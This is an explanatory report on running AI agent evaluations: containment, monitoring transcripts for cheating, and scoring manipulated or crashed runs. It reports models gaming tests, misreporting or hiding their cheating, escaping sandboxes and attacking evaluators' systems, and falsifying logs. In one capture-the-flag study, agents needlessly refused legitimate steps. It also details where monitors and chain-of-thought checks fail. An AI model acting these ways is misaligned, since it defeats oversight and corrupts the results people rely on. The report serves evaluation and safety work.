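A recorded copy of the web is safer than a live connection because the agent can't use it to send anything to a real person. OpenAI's web cache could also make live requests, which is how agents used it to reach the internet in May, so the copy must be complete before the evaluation starts. The agent may then need a page that nobody saved, and the evaluator has to remove any pages that contain the answers.

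A short list of approved sites lets agents use current documentation and tools. CAISI uses one in its cybersecurity evaluations, and METR's platform requires the exact name of every site. An incomplete list can cause failures unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, a download from Hugging Face also needs access to the separate addresses where the files are stored. If the evaluator leaves one out, the agent's connections fail and METR's harness doesn't report an error. A small trial run with a known solution would catch this before it lowered the scores.

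Neither compromise suits a test of how an agent finds and attacks unfamiliar targets. For that, a simulated network can supply the targets, as AISI's cyber ranges do, and a read-only store can supply the tools. If a test needs the live internet, Anthropic's rules call for the company and the evaluator to first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its scope.

Evaluators could also measure what they lose through containment by running a small sample of harmless research tasks with and without live access and comparing the scores. A person would watch every connected run. If the scores barely differed, there would be little reason to keep the connection open for similar tasks.

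## Can monitoring tell an honest run from a manipulated one?

Monitoring can find many manipulated runs, but it can't show that the rest were all honest. Agents often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, and many don't admit it when asked. Evaluators do best when they compare several kinds of evidence, including at least one the agent can't change.

Large evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, too many for people to read closely, so evaluators usually have a language model read them all. People then check the runs it flags.

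### What each kind of evidence can miss

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Whether the agent thought its actions were allowed | Anything the agent leaves out or doesn't regard as cheating |
| Chain of thought | Plans and doubts before an action | Actions with no written reasoning, or with reasoning that leaves out the real aim |
| Recorded actions | Commands, tool requests and their results | What a program does after the agent starts it |
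| Host and network records | Connections, new accounts, unusual use of resources | Cheating that stays inside the sandbox, and the reason for an action |

Suppose an agent copies its answer from a solution file left in the sandbox. In its final message, the agent may claim only that it solved the task, and it may not mention the file in its chain of thought. The recorded actions show that it opened the file, but the network log shows nothing unusual because no traffic left the sandbox. If the agent instead writes a program that looks up the answer online, the recorded actions may show little more than the program starting, so the network log is better evidence.

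Host and network records are the hardest for an agent to falsify, because machines outside the sandbox can produce them, but they are hard to interpret. In a hacking exercise, a burst of network scanning may be what the task requires. Shared logins can hide which run was responsible, and an overloaded host can lose events.

Recorded actions are the best evidence of most cheating, provided the monitor notices the relevant ones. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench in *Every Model Cheats*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check each transcript for cheating, then inspected several hundred runs by hand. Sonnet did well on short transcripts but missed more cheating in those with over 100 messages, and the average run had about 111.

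The researchers added three more checks. A program searched every transcript for suspicious patterns, such as a web search that named the competition a task came from. Claude then reconsidered any run in which the program had flagged something Claude had not, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The program raised many false alarms by design, because a legitimate attack on the target can contain the same commands as a cheat. The later checks removed these false alarms.

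Kouremetis and colleagues found that 78 of 506 runs (15%) without an instruction against cheating passed with the help of a cheat. CAISI had found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Better detection can't account for the whole gap, because the newer study used different models, gave agents web search, did not forbid them to look up solutions, and defined cheating more broadly.

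Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, was also one of the 22 models tested, and it had the second-lowest cheating rate. It may have cheated less than most of the others, or it may have been lenient towards reasoning like its own. The pattern search and human review reduce the risk of leniency, but using a judge from a different developer would have been a useful check.

### The UK institute's study of five models

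In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. Each task had rules and a defined scope, and no prompt encouraged the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
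| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates work out to about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. They include failed attempts. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be too large to explain by chance, but differences of one or two points mean little. A model could also score lower because its cheating was harder to detect.

AISI's monitor was a language model that read the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled both the individual actions and the whole run. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified. AISI doesn't give that estimate, but it describes the cheating rates as lower bounds. The test may have been too easy, because the cheating that people find by hand is probably the more obvious kind.

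The monitor found that OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models tended to bypass sandbox restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A monitor that looked only for web searches would therefore have undercounted the Claude models' attempts to cheat.

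AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. An admission is still a good reason to inspect a run, but a denial is very weak evidence that the run was honest, because even a sincere model may not think it broke the rules.

Reading the chain of thought did not always reveal cheating, for reasons that differed by model. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and The Decoder reports that it wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI couldn't include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

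An evaluator might solve the first problem by making the model reason before every action, though that would change the model's behaviour. It wouldn't help with GPT-5.6 Sol, which may write at length but leave out the relevant part. The 40% figure is somewhat worse than Thaman's result, in which 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning had no explicit rationale.

Reasoning about the rules didn't always stop the models from breaking them either. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action. Such a passage helps a monitor because it shows that the model knew about the rule. But a monitor that treats any mention of the rules as a sign of good behaviour would misjudge this case.

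In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. AISI found no damage or leaked information, but it thinks the attack could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. This review is a reasonable basis for publishing a score, but it can't rule out cheating that reviewers failed to recognise. AISI expects its current methods to become less effective as models improve.

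### How training can make reasoning less informative

Google has published evidence that penalising a model during training for reasoning that reveals cheating can hide the cheating instead of stopping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

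*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% increase reflects a real increase in shortcuts. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those the model discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would report a slight improvement. One that counted suspicious words would report a large improvement, even though the total had risen to 126.

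In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

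Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their chain of thought. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew that at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. A model that can leave something out of its chain of thought may not use that ability, but having it makes a chain of thought that shows no manipulation weaker evidence of honest work.

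### Why records belong outside the sandbox

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used.

A transcript is only as trustworthy as the system that records it. The harness should write the transcript from outside the sandbox, to storage the agent has no credentials for.

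Moving a record to a safe place protects it from later changes but doesn't make it accurate. The host and the network gateway should therefore keep their own records, with synchronised clocks and an identifier for each run. An evaluator can then look for discrepancies, such as a connection that matches no recorded action, much as ROME's developers compared their firewall and training records.

A mismatch may mean only that a log entry arrived late or that a background program checked for updates. But if the evaluator can't explain it, the transcript alone isn't enough to show that the run was honest.

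### Why OpenAI's monitors look more successful

OpenAI tested how well its newer monitors would have worked in the Hugging Face incident, and concludes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This seems hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it is cheating.

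The monitors did not run on the evaluations in the incident. Before July, OpenAI had used them mainly on training runs and internal coding agents. The retrospective test shows what the monitors might have done if OpenAI had switched them on.

The two organisations also measured different things. AISI measured how many cheating runs its methods could identify, so every miss lowered the result. To warn OpenAI of the attack, a monitor needed to catch only one of the many agents involved. Within three hours of the first post on the main message board, 53 agents had joined in. A monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each agent would have missed all 53 only about 0.4% of the time, even though it would miss 90% of cheating runs in an ordinary evaluation.

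Those chances would not be independent, since a monitor that misreads one agent's message may misread similar messages from others. In this case, though, OpenAI describes the agents' reasoning about deception as highly explicit, whereas Opus 4.7 in AISI's tests usually wrote no reasoning before cheating. OpenAI's system also examines actions and the model's internal activity, not just the chain of thought.

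Hindsight probably helped too. OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the behaviour seen in the incident before using it to review past runs, but doesn't explain how much of that improvement was included in the system used for the more-than-a-day estimate. A monitor that developers have adjusted after studying an attack should do well on that attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the test.

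Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. If that training works, chain-of-thought monitors should remain useful for longer, but evaluators still need evidence from outside the model to check whether it works.

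A warning more than a day ahead could also have come fairly late. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8 and began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. An alarm on July 10 would fit OpenAI's description, but by then agents had already been outside their sandboxes for two days.

### What a monitor's error rates mean

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs, and the agent cheats in 100 of them. A monitor catches 80% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

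| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All runs | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

About 90% of the flagged runs involve cheating, so reviewing them would be a good use of time. But if the evaluator removes only the flagged runs, 20 of the remaining 911 (about 2%) still involve cheating. Those 20 could matter a great deal if they are the only successes on the hardest tasks.

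The same monitor would be far less useful for a model that rarely cheats. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests models on tasks where they could exploit the scoring or cross a forbidden boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the lower rate, 1,000 runs would contain eight cheats. The monitor would catch about six and wrongly flag about ten honest runs, so most of its alarms would be false. At the higher rate, almost every alarm would be correct, but about a quarter of the runs it did not flag would involve cheating.

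When incidents are very rare, false alarms far outnumber real detections. Anthropic's July review found six runs with serious incidents among 141,006. A monitor with the same error rates would catch about five of them and raise 1,410 false alarms. A reviewer spending ten minutes on each flagged run would need about six working weeks to check them all.

Requiring a second check to confirm each alarm can reduce this burden. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 14 false alarms would remain, but the share of real incidents detected would also fall from 80% to 64%. Two models that read the same transcript are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the second check should preferably use different evidence, such as network records.

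OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the reasoning, the tool actions and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

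Evaluators need to measure these error rates on their own tasks. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 known cheats, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of cheating in the test set. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed, as well as the ones it flagged. In the example above, a random sample of 100 passed runs would contain about two cheats, so even a careful review could find none.

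### Who acts on an alarm

A review after the run can stop an evaluator from publishing a false score, but preventing harm during the run requires live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the agents.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Responders who are still unsure by then are therefore expected to pause, whereas after the security alert of June 27, staff who didn't recognise the danger could leave the run going.

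The 30 minutes don't include the time before an alert. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern, so an hour could pass between that point and a pause. Any time the system's first stage takes to detect the problem adds to that delay.

On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping an evaluation after a security tool's alert. If responders had treated that alert as severe and applied the new one-hour rule, they would have paused the agents about five hours earlier. But an hour is too slow for some actions; Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems in less than that.

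Actions with immediate effects outside the sandbox need a check before they happen. OpenAI's coding agent has an optional mode in which another model reviews requests that need elevated permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But it might not have stopped agents from setting up the main message board, because that required only the ordinary permissions for installing packages.

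An organisation also has to decide in advance who can stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is writing these responsibilities into its incident plan and building a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the staff it pages don't respond.

False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor can pause a whole evaluation. If every flag triggered a pause, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would almost certainly interrupt any batch of 1,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would interrupt about 1% of such batches. An evaluator can therefore reserve pauses for severe signs, such as a connection to a forbidden system, and send ordinary suspicions of cheating to a reviewer.

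Decoys can provide some of these clearer signals. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are traps designed to reveal an intruder. A tripwire could be a fake credential that no task needs. An honest agent might come across it, but an attempt to use it would give responders a much better reason to stop the run than a suspicious sentence in the agent's reasoning.

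## How should crashed and manipulated runs be counted?

Once reviewers have identified a manipulated run, the evaluator can count it as a pass, count it as a failure, exclude it from the score, or replace it with a new run after closing the loophole. The same options apply to a crashed run, except that it rarely produces work that could pass. The choice can change the score considerably, and the best option depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

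### One set of runs, many scores

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating, fails 25 and crashes on 5.

| Cheats | Crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Fail | Fail | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Fail | Excluded | 50 of 95 | 52.6% |
| Excluded | Fail | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Excluded | Excluded | 50 of 75 | 66.7% |

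The agent passed the grader 70% of the time and demonstrably did the work 50% of the time. The 50% score probably understates the agent's ability, because it might have succeeded without the shortcuts it took.

Excluding the 25 doubtful runs amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed two thirds of them, the same share as in the other runs. That may be too generous, because models in Thaman's benchmark cheated more often on the harder tasks, which they were least likely to solve honestly.

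The results support only a range for the agent's honest score, from 50% if it would have failed all 25 doubtful runs to 75% if it would have passed them all. This range does not include sampling error, which adds up to another 10 percentage points at either end, assuming the runs are independent. The range also holds only if reviewers found every cheat. If they caught only 80%, about five of the 50 passes counted as honest were cheats too, and the lower end falls to 45%.

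Repeating the doubtful runs in a repaired environment replaces the range with a single score. If the agent legitimately passes 10 of the 25 repeated runs, its score is 60%.

### When a repeat is fair

Repeating crashed runs can also bias the score. Suppose an agent uses a memory-intensive approach that always crashes in half its runs, and a lighter approach that works 80% of the time in the other half. Its score is 40% if crashes count as failures. If the evaluator repeats every crashed run until it finishes, the score rises to 80%, because only runs that use the lighter approach are graded. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how many repeats to allow and how to count a run if the last repeat also crashes.

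If a repair changes the conditions for every run, the evaluator should repeat every run. Anthropic's infrastructure noise study found that extra memory makes new approaches possible, so some of the 25 ordinary failures might become passes as well.

It also helps to decide whether a run was valid before looking at its score. Otherwise, evaluators may check the failed runs for technical faults but not the passing ones, and this can only raise the score. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that checks each run for serious errors, failed logins and missing data before the answers are scored.

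METR's standard set of about 1,000 runs should in theory take only a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks and people have to check the suspicious runs. AISI warns that pressure to test new models quickly may leave too little time for such checks.

### What caused the crash?

If a shared service goes down during a run, the evaluator should repeat the run, or exclude it if a repeat is impossible, because the outage is not evidence about the agent. How to count a run that exceeds a memory limit depends on why the limit was there. Running out of memory is a fair failure if the task was to work within 8 GB and the agent knew this. But if 8 GB was just the memory the host had available, the result reflects the evaluator's hardware as well as the agent.

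Sometimes the agent causes the crash. In SandboxEscapeBench, the crashes were typically caused by Claude Mythos Preview's attacks. The model's score of about 84% counts the crashed runs as failures, and excluding them would raise it to 100%. That would be too high, but 84% may be too low because some of the attacks might have worked on a sturdier system.

Faulty tasks should instead be removed entirely for every model. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, which tests customer service agents. The errors included a reference answer that broke the airline's policy. Across 13 models, the average chance of solving a task five times out of five was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

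The agents had rarely solved the faulty tasks reliably, so removing those tasks discarded little evidence of ability. However, the researchers began by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, which is a good way to find unfairly hard tasks but would miss ones that are too easy to pass.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating.

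METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends working. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length.

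In the usual form of this curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). The number *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
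| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule determined whether the model appeared behind or ahead of its rivals. The Decoder notes that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, above the first estimate and far below the third.

The range is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

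The curve then magnifies small differences. Take an invented agent that passes 80% of one-hour tasks, and fit the curve through that point and its result on eight-hour tasks:

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Resulting time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 19 hours |
| 70% | 210 hours |

If reviewers relabel a tenth of the eight-hour runs from failure to success, the horizon can rise from 19 hours to 210. The success rate barely falls between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, so the curve has to extend far beyond the longest task before it reaches one half. Horizon estimates are uncertain even without a dispute about cheating. METR (2026) had written in January that its error bars were typically a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models.

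METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

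In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would reduce the need to extrapolate beyond the data, but evaluators would still have to decide how to count runs in which the agent cheated.

### Tests of dangerous capability

For an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. In the 100-run example, this is a reason to plan for 75% rather than 50%.

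The evaluator should also look at what each cheat involved. Copying a flag from a published walkthrough shows only that an agent can search the web, but breaking into the machine hosting the test takes real hacking skill, perhaps more than the task required. It would be strange for a hacking evaluation to give the agent no credit for that. The simplest solution is to mark the original task as failed and report the break-in as a separate finding.

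Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown ability. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. The copied flag would be useless against a new target, but the skill used in the break-in might carry over. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code is poor evidence that it could complete a software project that takes a person 270 hours.

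Even 75% is not a true upper limit, because some of the 25 ordinary failures may not reflect a lack of ability. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe capture-the-flag runs with unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents declining important steps as "too dangerous". A model without that reluctance, or a user who knew how to get round it, might have done better.

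### Tests of behaviour

An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent tries to cheat has to count failed attempts too. If 10 of the 25 failed runs in the example included an unsuccessful attempt, the agent tried to cheat in at least 30 of the 100 runs, although only 20 attempts affected the score. Runs that crashed before the agent had a chance to cheat should not count towards the total.

In CAISI's logs, every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from clues in the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right, so an evaluator who counted only successful cheating would have recorded no cases of this behaviour.

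Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how common a behaviour is in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happens in runs that fail anyway, the capability score needs little correction, even if the behaviour is worrying.

A fall in detected attempts does not always mean that models are misbehaving less. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

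### Comparisons between models

Excluding cheated runs can give a higher score to the model that cheats more. Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly. The first fails the other 50, while the second cheats successfully on 40 of them and fails 10. With cheated runs excluded, the first model scores 50% (50 of 100) and the second scores 83% (50 of 60).

| Treatment of cheating | First model | Second model |
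|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 50% |
| Excluded | 50% | 83% |
| Success | 50% | 90% |

Only the rule that counts cheats as failures gives the two models the same score. It may underrate the second model, which might have solved some of the 40 tasks honestly if it had tried. Rerunning those tasks without the loophole would show whether it could.

CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and counting them as failures when they are common. Discarding them does little harm at low rates. The highest rate of successful cheating in CAISI's review was 4.8%, and discarding that many runs instead of failing them would raise a score of 50% only to 52.5%. But CAISI doesn't say what rate counts as common, so evaluators who compare models should choose one rule and apply it to every model.

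Models also need the same resources and the same number of repeats. If one model often runs out of memory, the evaluator can raise the limit, but should then raise it for every model and rerun them all. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, calls for the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It lets evaluators adapt the prompts if they want to measure each model's best performance.

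### What a report should disclose

A reader who disagrees with the scoring rule should be able to apply another one. For the 100-run example, a short table would be enough (the details are invented):

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Resource limits | 8 GB of memory, four processor cores and four hours per run |
| Crash rate | 5 of 100 runs, three at the memory limit and two in an outage, none repeated |
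| Flagged runs | 24, of which reviewers confirmed 20 as successful cheats and cleared four |
| Review method | A model read every transcript, and people read the flagged runs and a random 20 of the others |
| Scoring rule | Cheats and crashes count as failures |
| Outcomes | 50 honest passes, 20 passes by cheating, 25 failures, 5 crashes |

If the agent attempts each task several times, the report should also give outcomes by task. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether excluding some runs would remove the hardest tasks altogether. A list with one line per run would show this without revealing the tasks or their answers.

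Current guidance covers much of this list but leaves the scoring rule largely to the evaluator. CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts or, if they can't, their configurations and review methods. After SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, public transcripts let them check how far this had affected the leaderboard. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft standard that covers agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results.

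In its account of its manual transcript reviews, AISI doesn't explain whether it counts the runs it catches as failures, excludes them or repeats them. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff at AISI, CAISI and METR, write in their guide that the goal of the analysis should determine whether to exclude affected runs, estimate the missing values or keep the incomplete data. In their example, they removed incomplete runs before looking for refusals. That was reasonable for their purpose, but removing such runs when calculating a capability score would hide the crash rate.

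The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the code and all relevant settings, to document any faults, and to consider repeating the affected parts. Its guidance doesn't formally cover agent evaluations, but the network says its practices apply to many of them.

METR's page on GPT-5.6 Sol gives the result under three scoring rules, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters. But it doesn't state how many runs METR flagged, which they would need to check the calculation.
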